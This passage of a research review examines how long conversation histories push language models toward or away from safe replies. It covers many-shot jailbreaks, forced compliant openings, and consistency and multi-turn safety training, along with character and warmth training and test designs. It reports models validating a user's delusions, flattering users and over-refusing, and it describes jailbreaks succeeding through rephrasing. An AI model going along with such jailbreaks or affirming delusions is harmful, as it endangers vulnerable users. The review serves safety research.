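| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Cleaning the input was enough for the harmful questions but not for the insults. The combination did best on three of the four sets when measured by the probability of the bad answer, which is the more sensitive measure. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that cleaning worked partly because an 8-billion-parameter model handles unfamiliar labels poorly. Larger models might handle them better, and Anil et al. found that changing the labels, if anything, made the attack on Claude 2.0 more effective.

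The slope is the change in the logarithm of the bad answer's negative log-probability each time the number of examples doubles. A negative slope means the bad answer becomes more probable as examples accumulate. Training moved the slope for insults from −0.013 to +0.001, so the examples then had almost no effect. For the second set of harmful questions, the slope after training was +0.010, so a history of misconduct made the model slightly less likely to misbehave.

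The slope for the first set was still −0.011 after training. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the trained model would begin to fail on those questions at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They stopped at 48 examples because they treated the model's context window as 8,192 tokens. Chen and colleagues later gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 256 examples, so it should be possible to test the prediction directly.

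The side effects were mostly small. The trained model refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous, and it still refused the dangerous ones. Anil et al. had worried that removing this weakness would damage in-context learning in general, but the trained model did as well as before on the one task that tested this, labelling ones and zeros as odd or even, which it could learn only from examples. However, in long ordinary conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the original model's reply 53% of the time and the trained model's 22%. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists, and its developers expect that more varied conversations in the training data would fix this.

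### Why the two studies disagree

Anil et al. trained on at most ten examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested only lengths within their training range. The slope Ackerman and Panickssery measured might turn negative again past 65 examples. This difference in test lengths can't fully explain the different results, though, because Anil et al. also tested histories as short as those in their training data and saw no flattening.

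Ackerman and Panickssery report that the fine-tuned model generalised beyond its training set only when that set included attacks with made-up labels. The variety may have stopped the model from memorising one format and taught it to distinguish its own reply from any conversation shown to it. In another experiment, they tried to sharpen that distinction by also training the model to predict some of the fake assistant's bad replies. This flattened the slopes remarkably well, but they abandoned the method because the model might have been learning to misbehave.

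The models also differed. Anil et al. ran their reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0. Applying both training sets to the same model would be the obvious way to settle the matter, but nobody has done so.

In Bayesian terms, training could flatten the curve by raising the prior probability of the third pattern, in which the assistant goes along and then corrects itself. More bad examples don't make plain misconduct any more likely relative to that pattern. If training makes the pattern 50 times as probable as plain misconduct before the conversation starts, the rate of misconduct will level off at about 2%, however long the history.

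### Recovering from a bad beginning

A model can also go wrong within a single reply. If the reply begins with "Sure, here's how", a refusal becomes unlikely. In 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed that safety training is shallow because it mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so a user who gets the model past those tokens without a refusal has mostly bypassed it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes the remedy Qi and colleagues used, which was to train on replies that start out compliant and switch to a refusal at a random point.

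In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a related method. They started a model's replies with harmful text and trained the model, at every token of that text, to predict the same next words as it would at the start of a fresh reply. A model that would have begun by refusing therefore learns to start refusing at any point in the reply.

Before training, a forced opening raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 36 in Gemma 3 27B. After training, the opening had no effect on either model in a test with 50 new requests. Llama's score on a test of general knowledge fell only slightly, from 59.4% to 58.6%.

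These tests did not involve long conversations. A forced opening is a concession of only a few words, whereas Lee's history contained dozens of complete replies that the model had to disown. Ackerman and Panickssery's training was closer to Lee's case, but their examples were unrelated questions and answers rather than a relationship that developed over time. It is still unknown whether learning to recover partway through a reply helps a model recover from its earlier replies.

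### Training for the same answer with and without the context

Consistency training starts from the observation that a model often behaves well when asked directly and badly when something misleading surrounds the request. The developer takes a plain request, records the model's own answer y, and then trains the model to give y when the misleading material is present. In the most common version, training minimises

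loss = −log P(y | request with misleading context)

The loss is lowest when the model is certain to give the answer it would have given anyway. Another version compares the model's internal activations in the two cases instead of its words. Because the model generates the answers itself, developers don't have to write new ones whenever their policies change.

Irpan and colleagues applied the method to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 830 to 1,330 examples per model in which a jailbreak had turned a refusal into compliance. Training the model to match answers cut the success rate of attacks on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%, but also made it refuse noticeably more harmless requests that looked dangerous. Averaged over two tests of each kind, this model complied with 5.7% of the attacks and answered 75.5% of the harmless requests, compared with 38.1% and 88.3% for the model trained to match activations.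 The researchers did not add the examples that developers normally use to counter over-refusal. Some of their jailbreaks hid a harmful request in a long list of harmless ones, but their main experiments did not follow a model through a long conversation.

In one experiment by Gautam and colleagues, a user rejected every answer from Gemma 3 27B for 20 rounds with a neutral message such as "I don't think that's right, try again". Gemma models tend to respond to this with what reads like mounting distress. The researchers also told the model about a command that would delete it, to see whether it would use the command. They trained the model on 1,868 of these histories, paired with calm answers based on its replies to the original request alone.

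| Training | Highly distressed at round 20, everyday requests | Highly distressed at round 20, puzzles | Used the deletion command, everyday requests | Used the deletion command, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 89% | 42% | 47% |
| Ordinary instruction examples | 78% | 47% | 18% | 9% |
| Matching answers | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Matching activations | 90% | 87% | 45% | 39% |

Consistency training that matched the model's answers almost eliminated the effect of the history, even on requests absent from the training data. Matching the model's activations instead generally increased the signs of distress, as did two other methods that worked on its internals. Developers therefore can't assume that every form of consistency training will help. These results also measure the model's composure, and a calm model could still agree with a user's delusion.

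A second experiment used histories that grow more persuasive as they get longer. The researchers gave a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model up to 32 harmless-looking facts about an unnamed person. After 32 facts about a tyrant or villain, the model spoke as that character 93% of the time, and its average safety score fell from 100 to 11. Training the model to match answers, with Hitler as the only example, stopped it from speaking as any of the 44 characters tested and returned its score to 100. Training on Gandhi instead worked just as well.

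The Gandhi result shows that the model had learned to ignore any character implied by such facts. Before training, it had also adopted harmless characters such as Marie Curie, but afterward it no longer did. Matching the model's attention weights preserved more of the distinction between harmless characters and villains but protected the model less, since the rate at which it adopted villains fell only to 49%. All of the methods failed when the facts came after the question.

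A more basic drawback for long conversations is that consistency training pushes the effect of context towards zero, whether that effect made the model safer or less safe. This is what a developer wants when the history consists of flattery or bad examples. But GPT-5.2 gave better answers because Lee's messages were in its context, and training on histories like his would teach it to answer as if they weren't. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. To avoid this, a developer would have to decide which parts of a conversation are irrelevant, and perhaps keep the user's disclosures in both versions while removing only the assistant's bad replies from one.

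The method also depends on the model answering the plain request well. Irpan and colleagues trained only on cases where it did, and note that a model could otherwise become consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) reports that Africa and Mani have since shown that consistency training can worsen misalignment a model already has. Grok joined Lee's story from the first message, so its own answers would be poor training data.

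### Whether short training exchanges explain the decline

If developers train mostly on short exchanges, a long conversation may fall outside what the training covered. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *SaFeR-Steer*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images and text, on either single requests or conversations of up to ten exchanges. They then tested every version on the same kind of conversation, often with a harmful aim that emerged late. The table gives the percentage that passed.

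| Training | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 27.1 |
| Single requests, example answers | 21.8 | 41.9 |
| Single requests, then reinforcement learning | 17.1 | 32.4 |
| Conversations, example answers | 41.6 | 57.6 |
| Conversations, then reinforcement learning | 55.5 | 70.2 |

Training on single requests only partly carried over to conversations, and subsequent reinforcement learning reversed some of the gain. Training on conversations worked much better. The full method also raised the model's safety on single requests from 48.3% to 81.8%.

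In the reinforcement learning stage, another model played the user and adapted its attacks to what the trained model had just said. The reward for a conversation combined its worst reply with its average:

reward = λ × lowest score + (1 − λ) × average score

Suppose four replies score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.7, but with λ at 0.5 the reward is only 0.4, so one bad reply matters even when the rest are good. Removing either the worst-reply term or the adaptive attacks lowered the final safety rate from 55.5% to 51.1%. Skipping the example conversations lowered it to 24.5%, so most of the benefit depended on showing the model good behaviour in conversations before reinforcement learning began.

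Hu and colleagues also report that models that others trained on single requests "collapse" in conversation. One scored 73.2% for safety on single requests and 26.9% on conversations. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the pass marks differ. A conversation passes only if its replies average at least 2.8 on a scale from −3 to 3, which leaves little room for even one imperfect reply. If each reply independently had a 73.2% chance of a perfect score, only 15% of six-reply conversations would be perfect throughout. A model could therefore show a drop of this size without becoming less safe as the conversation went on.

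The comparison of training methods avoids this problem because every version of the model faced the same test. But the training conversations came from the same process as the test conversations and contained several replies each, so the model trained on them may have done better partly because the test was familiar or because it received more training. Hu and colleagues also did not test the final messages without their history, so their results show that training on conversations made the model safer in conversations, but not that it changed the context effect.

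The full method did raise the same model's safety score on SafeMT, a separate test of conversations, from 42.3 to 67.0, and it reduced successful attacks at every length tested. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) reports a 19% gain on SafeMT for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, using another method designed for conversations. Neither test included a version of the model trained on an equal amount of short material.

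Some evidence suggests that short training can help with long histories. When Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to resist jailbreaks, without any histories of rejection, its average distress score over 20 rounds on the puzzles fell from 4.50 to 0.81 out of 10. Training it with a different method to resist flattery raised the score to 5.91. What the training teaches a model to ignore may matter as much as the length of the examples. The results of Anil et al. also suggest this, since training on ten-example histories did not flatten the slope even though the data included the attack.

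Fine-tuning for another purpose might also weaken a model's safety later in a conversation. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical ethics, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 for the first reply to 5.5 for the third. For models specialised in medicine, it fell below 4.0. The paper suggests medical fine-tuning may have created new weaknesses. But the user was trying to break down the models' safeguards over those three messages, so the decline reflects both the history and harder requests.

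Salmani and Lewis chose not to compare training methods. Besides the effect of earlier concessions, they suggest that their models may have used information in a long context unevenly. Too little training on long conversations could make either problem worse, but their experiment can't show whether it did.

The effect of training on longer conversations is even harder to isolate in the large commercial models, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 differ in many other ways. The gains OpenAI published for its May 2026 safety updates don't show how much of the improvement came from this training.

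## Character training, warmth and reasoning as possible causes

AI companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to say why Lee's history made GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 more protective and GPT-4o less so. Researchers have suggested that the cause might be the character a company trains into a model, its warmth, or whether it reasons before answering. In controlled experiments, training for warmth made models agree more often with false beliefs, and character training made their manner steadier, which doesn't necessarily make them safer. The evidence on reasoning is mixed. The experiments on character and warmth used single messages or very short conversations, so they can't show that either one determines whether a long history makes a model more or less safe.

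### Values or a list of harms

Nicholls and colleagues suspect that the split comes from how companies approach safety. A company can train a model on specific harmful scenarios, which may not prepare it for others, or train it on a coherent set of values and rely on it to apply them. They conjecture that a model with coherent values keeps a stable role and treats the conversation as information about the user, while a model trained on specific scenarios takes its role from the conversation. If the assistant has been Anima in earlier turns, the second kind of model would become Anima too.

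Part of the researchers' evidence comes from the replies to a message in which Lee says he has decided to stop taking his medication. All five models advised him to consult the person who prescribed it, and the researchers think companies probably trained for this scenario after press reports about ChatGPT and psychiatric medication. The riskier models were less cautious in less familiar situations. But the report the researchers cite appeared in June 2025, and the version of GPT-4o they tested dates from May 2024, so its advice must have had another source. GPT-4o also undercut its advice. After 116 turns, it accepted that mood stabilisers dulled Lee's perception of the simulation and offered to log the signals that came through without them.

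### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Claude is the conjecture's main example. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for it, a long document describing the values the company wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. The previous constitution was a list of separate principles, such as choosing whichever response is least racist or sexist (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic now argues that a model needs to understand the reasons behind its values to use good judgement in new situations. Claude uses the constitution to produce its own training data, including conversations where the document might matter, replies that fit it, and rankings of possible replies.

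The constitution came out two months after Claude Opus 4.5, but an earlier leak connects the two. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that a user got the newly released model to reproduce a long document about its values, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used the document in training.

OpenAI describes a different method, called safe completions. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that older training taught models to judge a user's intent and then either comply or refuse. The newer method judges the model's answer instead. Each category of harm has a written policy. In reinforcement learning, one score, s, measures how well the answer follows the policy, and another, h, measures how much it helps the user. Both run from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is

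r = h × s

Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. General advice that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policies, compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated the versions about equally safe (0.90 for the one trained on safe completions and 0.87 for the one trained to refuse). They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained version's in 30%. The safe-completion version also gave a third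 fewer clearly unsafe answers. This is good evidence that the method works for requests about wrongdoing. Automated grading that also covered hate speech, erotic content and private data gave broadly similar results. Yuan and colleagues did not test delusions or long conversation histories.

### How well the conjecture fits the models

GPT-5.2 is a problem for the conjecture. It did as well as Claude with Lee, yet OpenAI's published method relies on a policy for each category of harm, which sounds more like the rules-based approach. The two companies' methods overlap, though. OpenAI's helpfulness score also rewards answers that support the user's wellbeing, and Anthropic keeps fixed rules for a few extreme dangers and gives Claude more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice.

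Neither approach has reliably produced safe models. OpenAI had already built safe completions into GPT-5 when GPT-5.0 Instant helped Lee construct his delusion. Anthropic has trained Claude with a constitution of some kind since 2023, but in the 30-day experiment by Sterna and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 never recognised possible illness, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The decision to use a constitution doesn't explain that difference, because it applied to both models.

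A simpler explanation is that some companies had worked on this harm. Nicholls and colleagues report that Anthropic measured encouragement of delusions before releasing Opus 4.5, and that OpenAI announced improvements in handling mental health and emotional reliance for the updates after GPT-5. They also take GPT-5.2's use of much the same metaphor in all three of its answers about consciousness as a sign of targeted training. By contrast, GPT-4o came out before the problem was widely known, and the safety documentation for Gemini 3 Pro focused on catastrophic risks.

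If this explanation is right, training on specific harms worked, which is almost the opposite of the conjecture. This explanation also accounts for GPT-5.2 more easily than the conjecture does. But the evidence is still a comparison of five models that also differ in company, release date, size and training data, and a company may have done safety work it didn't publish.

The companies' training methods may also have affected how the models answered with no conversation history. Asked whether it returned Lee's love, Claude said it couldn't give a confident yes or no. Nicholls and colleagues connect this to Claude's constitution, which allows it to express uncertainty about consciousness. They also suggest that safe completions made GPT-5.2 more charitable towards Lee's first messages, so it read his talk of running the simulation as a metaphor. Both models became firmer after 50 turns, so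 part of their improvement may reflect training that left them too accommodating at the start.

### Choosing a character

Marks and colleagues offer a more precise account of how training could give a model a stable role. Pretraining leaves the model with many hypotheses about what the assistant is like. Each example in post-training makes some of them more probable and others less, but doesn't reduce them to a single character. The conversation then shifts the probabilities again. In symbols, with ∝ meaning "is proportional to",

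P(character | training, history) ∝ P(character | training) × P(history | character)

This applies the Bayesian account of repeated examples to whole characters. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaking in the same way. They say the examples provide overwhelming evidence that the assistant complies with every request, and this evidence displaces the default character.

Their account suggests that developers should ask what kind of character would give the answer they are rewarding, but it doesn't favour values over rules as such. Suppose a company wants its model to keep some instructions secret. If the model is trained to reply "I don't know", it also learns that the assistant lies, which it wouldn't learn from being trained to reply "I can't say". Similarly, training a model to refuse a list of harmful requests could produce an assistant that cares about people or one that merely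 follows the list, depending on which character best explains the examples.

Narrow training can change a model's general character, at least for the worse. Models trained to write insecure code for simple programming tasks went on to express a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, although the code was essentially the same. It is less clear whether training on specific good responses has equally broad effects.

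Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Tice and others increased the share of pretraining text that described AI systems behaving well or badly. Assistants made from models that saw more descriptions of good behavior behaved better, and those made from models that saw more descriptions of bad behavior behaved worse. This supports one premise of Anthropic's approach, that a model can learn how to behave from text about what an AI is like, but it doesn't show that the resulting character would last through a conversation like Lee's.

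### The same model with different character training

A proper test of the conjecture would train one copy of a model on values and another on specific harms, then give both the same long conversation histories. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B each to adopt 11 characters, including a poetic one, a loving one and one devoted to human flourishing.

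Each character began as a constitution of about ten first-person statements. In the first stage of training, a larger model answered questions in character, and the smaller model learned to prefer those answers to its own. In the second stage, the smaller model wrote about its own character and held conversations with itself, then trained on 12,000 of the resulting texts.

The researchers first tried to talk the models out of character, for example by telling them to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. They then used a classifier, a separate model trained to recognise the 11 characters, to check whether the answers still fitted the character. Models that had only a system prompt describing the character often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering the models' activations worked better for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen. The trained models stayed in character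 best on average.

A second test used a very short injected history. The original model, without character training, answered a question, and a trained model then took over and replied to the message "Tell me more". The table shows how well the classifier recognised the intended character in the trained model's reply, as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when both are perfect.

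| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

So training can make a model less likely to copy the manner of a reply it inherited, but it isn't clear which part of the second stage was responsible. That stage added a good deal of training, including 2,000 ten-turn conversations, so practice with conversations may have helped the models as much as reflecting on their character did. One inherited reply is also a much weaker test than the dozens in Lee's history.

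More importantly, the scores measure whether a character persists, regardless of its traits. They are averages over all 11 characters, including a flatterer who always agrees with the user and a saboteur who hides bad advice behind a helpful tone. A steady character protects someone like Lee only if it will challenge him. The flatterer could resist every attempt to change its manner and still tell him that the simulation was real.

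The choice of values seems to matter. Maiya and colleagues had the models choose between pairs of traits in ordinary conversations, and inferred their choices from the replies. Both the flourishing and the loving characters became less likely to choose traits such as arrogance. The flourishing character, which is described as telling hard truths, put more weight on ethics and less on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The loving character was gentler and more contemplative. These preferences concern style, and the researchers did not test how either character would respond to a delusion.

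*DelusionEval* and the experiment with Lee could both supply the missing histories. The training is also feasible. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trains four base models on one value at a time, using two training methods, and measures how this changes their adherence to other values. Researchers could then give the same models a long delusional conversation.

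### Training for warmth

The evidence that warmth can do harm is much more direct. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real conversations to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

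The original models got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The researchers also added a sentence to some questions, such as one in which the user expressed a feeling or stated a wrong answer as their own belief. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Added to the question | Extra errors, in percentage points |
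|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

(The figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. In the one behind the last row, the gap with nothing added was 6.8 points.)

Lee's messages combine distress with false beliefs, the conditions in which warm models did worst. What a user reveals in a single message can therefore make a warm model less accurate relative to its original version. The effect might grow as someone reveals more over a long conversation, but the experiment did not test this.

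Several checks suggest that the warmth itself was responsible. Three models trained on cold rewrites of the same conversations did about as well as the original models or better. Warm replies were shorter, but the effect was still 7.0 points after Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for length. They acknowledge that warm and cold replies might differ in other ways too. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that instructing two of the models to be warm, rather than training them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

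The warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals did. Warmth training might therefore explain why a model goes along with a delusion, but it is a poor explanation for why the foot-in-the-door scripts or many-shot jailbreaking work.

Claude shows that a warm model can be safe. It was the warmest model after Lee's full conversation, while GPT-4o had the lowest average warmth of the five. Across the experiment, warmth did not consistently rise or fall with Risk or Safety. This doesn't contradict the findings of Ibrahim and colleagues, who compared models with their own earlier versions, whereas Claude and GPT-4o differ in nearly everything. Warmth could make a model more inclined to agree while other parts of its training more than offset that effect. In its updates between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI aimed to both restore warmth and strengthen safeguards, and GPT-5.2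 was much safer with Lee than the model that wrote the transcript.

### GPT-4o's updates and the approval of users

The history of GPT-4o also seems to point to warmth as a cause. Reports of delusions linked to it were rare in its first year and increased after OpenAI's updates made it more flattering and emotionally engaging. Nicholls and colleagues find the timing suggestive, but note that reports may have increased because of growing press and public attention rather than a rise in cases.

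The updates can't explain GPT-4o's decline with Lee, because the researchers tested the version that came before them. That version rarely showed concern for Lee and flattered him only mildly, yet it accepted his premises more and more as the conversation got longer. Greater warmth may have made users more attached to a model that already had this weakness.

Training on user approval is a separate possible cause. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, so it can learn to please people even when that makes its answers less accurate. Ko and Geiping note that researchers usually attribute sycophancy to this training, but that it also appears in models trained with feedback based on a constitution. Ibrahim and colleagues used no ratings in their warmth training, so their experiment shows that a model can become more sycophantic without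 any reward for pleasing users. It doesn't show how much such a reward adds.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning gives a model a chance to notice that a conversation has gone wrong before it replies. In the arithmetic experiment by Sinha and colleagues, it protected models from their own earlier mistakes. But with Lee, the two safer models ran without reasoning, while Gemini and Grok, two of the three riskier ones, ran with it. So a model can respond safely to a history like Lee's without reasoning, and reasoning doesn't guarantee a safe response. It may still have an effect, since the models differ in many other ways and Grok's reasoning was only one to three sentences long.

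Comparisons within one model are more informative. Nicholls and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning in a pilot and found it about equally safe either way. In *DelusionEval*, more reasoning likewise made little difference to GPT-5.4. Both models were already fairly safe, so reasoning may have had little room to improve them.

What a model has learned to reason about also matters. OpenAI trained an earlier reasoning model, o3, to think through its safety policies before deciding whether to refuse. Yuan and colleagues show that o3 refused a blunt question about pyrotechnics but gave full technical details when the same question sounded more professional. In its reasoning about the second version, o3 treated the question as an engineering problem and planned a precise answer. A long conversation can similarly make a request look innocent, and a model that accepts that interpretation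 will reason from it.

Reasoning can also support a safe reply. Two of Claude's replies to Lee included reasoning by accident, as the researchers had left the feature off. In one, after 116 turns, Claude identified his depression and isolation as vulnerabilities, reviewed its own part in making him worse, and considered how to tell him the truth without abandoning him. But Claude took much the same position in most of its other replies, which showed no reasoning. A better test would turn reasoning on and off in a model that usually fails but can recognise its mistakes afterwards, such as Gemini 3 Pro.

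## How to test which way history pushes a model

Two models can reach the same score after the same conversation for different reasons, as models X and Z did in the earlier calculation. To find the reasons, a tester can keep the final request fixed and change one part of the history at a time.

### Eight histories and one final request

Suppose the final request is "I've decided to stop taking my tablets. Can you write to the pharmacy to cancel them?" The tester writes several versions of a conversation about everyday matters to come before it.

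In one version, three of the user's messages mention in passing that they hear voices at night. In the other, those messages mention traffic at night instead, in about as many words. At three other points, the user describes a smaller health decision, such as skipping a blood test, and the assistant either suggests asking a doctor first or congratulates the user on trusting their instincts. The assistant never refers to the voices or the traffic, so the same replies fit both versions.

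The tester varies the length by adding harmless conversation at the start. Adding it later would also move the voices and the advice further from the final request, and that distance could itself affect the model's response.

Two versions of each part make eight histories. A ninth condition, with no history, gives the baseline for the context effect.

| Contrast | What stays the same | What it measures |
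|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice minus safe advice | User's messages and length | Imitation |
| Voices minus traffic | Assistant's replies and length | Use of evidence |
| Long minus short | Disclosures and advice | Length alone |

The design has two weak points. First, the filler is harmless conversation in which the assistant behaves well, so it adds some good conduct as well as length. A second filler made of unrelated text would show whether this matters. Second, the "safe" assistant ignores the voices, which a careful assistant would not do. A history in which it responds to them properly is also worth testing, but it can't be one of the eight because those replies would make no sense after a remark about traffic.

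Here are invented results for the four short histories, using a model that replies safely 70% of the time with no history.

| User mentions | Safe advice earlier | Unsafe advice earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 75% | 50% |
| Voices | 90% | 80% |

The context effect is +10 points after the history with voices and unsafe advice, so the model seems to have improved a little, but the contrasts show two larger, opposing effects behind that figure. Unsafe advice lowers the rate by 25 points with traffic and by 10 with voices, an average of 17.5. Voices raise it by 15 points after safe advice and by 30 after unsafe advice, an average of 22.5.

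The unsafe advice lowers the log-odds by 1.10 with traffic and by 0.81 with voices, so the drop is about a quarter smaller when the voices are mentioned. In percentages, the drop with voices looks less than half as large as the drop with traffic, largely because percentages have less room to move near 100.

### Harmless final requests

To measure over-refusal, the tester also needs a harmless version of the final request, such as one for a letter cancelling hay fever tablets because the season is over. The model over-refuses if it doesn't write the letter, but not if it writes the letter and also asks about the voices.

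Suppose a history raises the rate of cautious replies from 70% to 90% for the dangerous request, and from 5% to 25% for the harmless one. A standard measure of how well someone tells two cases apart is

d′ = z(cautious when dangerous) − z(cautious when harmless)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here d′ falls from 2.17 to 1.96. The model has become more cautious and slightly worse at telling danger from its absence.

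A bare refusal may not be a good reply, even to the dangerous request. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, compares a chatbot's abrupt refusal to a psychotherapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. Patients whose therapy ends early tend to have poorer outcomes. This doesn't prove that chatbot refusals do harm, but it is a reason to score any help the model offers the user as well as what it withholds.

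### Injected, replayed and self-generated histories

The eight histories above are injected, so every model reads the same text. Other kinds of history are more realistic but less controlled.

| History | User's messages | Assistant's replies | What it controls | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | Fixed | Fixed | Everything before the final request | Whether the model would have reached that point |
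| Replayed | From a real user | From the original chatbot | The same text for every model, at many points | A fixed final request |
| Self-generated, scripted user | Fixed | The model's own | The user's side | The user's reactions |
| Self-generated, simulated user | Written by another model | The model's own | The opening and the user's character | Identical histories |

Another problem with both injected and replayed histories is that a model may process another model's replies differently from its own, even though it rarely identifies them as foreign.

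Replaying real conversations can also introduce selection bias. *DelusionEval* used excerpts chosen because the original chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o had written at least 64% of those excerpts, yet a rerun of GPT-4o showed delusional behaviours in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. The researchers expected a drop, because a second attempt will usually look better than a reply chosen for being bad. The original chats may also have included system prompts and memories that the rerun lacked. To find out whether a new model has improved, a tester should therefore rerun the old one instead of using its original replies as the baseline.

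When the user is simulated, the tested model's own replies affect how hard the test is. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit by researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere, the model Kimi K2 played a trusting user, instructed to let itself be led into delusional thinking but not to start it. A chatbot that resists early will probably face a calmer user later, so its safe replies at the end don't show that the history made it safer. Simulated users can also be implausible. One reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while still chatting, and ChatGPT-5 responded positively.

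Swapping conversation histories between two models would combine realism with control. Each model holds its own conversation with the simulated user, then answers the same final request twice, once after its own conversation and once after the other model's. If one model replies safely after both conversations and the other replies unsafely after both, the models differ either in how they respond to a history or in how safe they were to begin with. The no-history condition can distinguish these explanations. If both models reply safely after one conversation and unsafely after the other, the difference lies in what the conversations contain.

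### Anthropic's tests of recovery

*Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (December 2025) describes how Anthropic tests whether Claude can recover from a conversation that has gone wrong. Anthropic has newer models continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, which users shared through its feedback button. Older Claude models wrote the earlier replies, some of them inappropriate. The table gives the percentage of appropriate responses on this test and two others about suicide and self-harm, all without a system prompt.

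| Model | Single message, clear risk | Simulated conversation | Prefilled real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |

The three models are within 1.5 points of each other on single messages but 55 points apart on the prefilled conversations, so testing only single messages would have missed most of the difference between them.

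These figures measure how the models behaved with the history, but not how much the history changed their behavior, because Anthropic did not report how they answered the same final messages without it. The columns also can't be compared with each other, since they use different conversations. Anthropic says only that the prefilled test measures whether a newer model can recover from a less aligned version of itself.

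A second prefilled test measured sycophancy, and the models did much worse. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction, which makes the highest achievable score unclear. Anthropic still sees significant room for improvement. It attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushback, which users can find excessive, and says it reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5.

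Opus 4.5 did very well when it wrote its own side of the conversation. In simulated conversations lasting dozens of exchanges, all three models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. A model can thus be good at avoiding these behaviors but poor at recovering once a conversation has gone wrong, and only an injected history tests whether it can recover.

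Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. For the mental health section of their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 simulated users by following instructions that policy experts wrote. The section reports no tests with prefilled real conversations. Without a system prompt, the model safely handled 99.3% of risky single messages about suicide and self-harm, but only 60% of simulated conversations.

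As in the tests by Hu and colleagues, that gap could appear without any decline, because one bad reply can fail a whole conversation. If each reply independently had a 95% chance of being appropriate, only about 60% of ten-reply conversations would pass. There may also be some real decline, since Anthropic's reviewers saw the model relax limits it had set earlier in a conversation. Scoring each reply separately would help show how much of the gap comes from decline.

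### How many replies a test needs

Suppose a history raises the rate of safe replies from 70% to 80%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the change (80% power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of independent replies needed in each condition is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.70, p₂ is 0.80 and p̄ is their average. The answer is 294 per condition, or 588 in all.

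To test whether two models respond differently to a history, the tester compares their context effects. If one model rises from 70% to 80% and the other falls from 70% to 60%, the effects differ by 20 points. The test then has four cells, one for each model with and without the history, and each needs

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.21 + 0.16 + 0.21 + 0.24) / 0.20² ≈ 161

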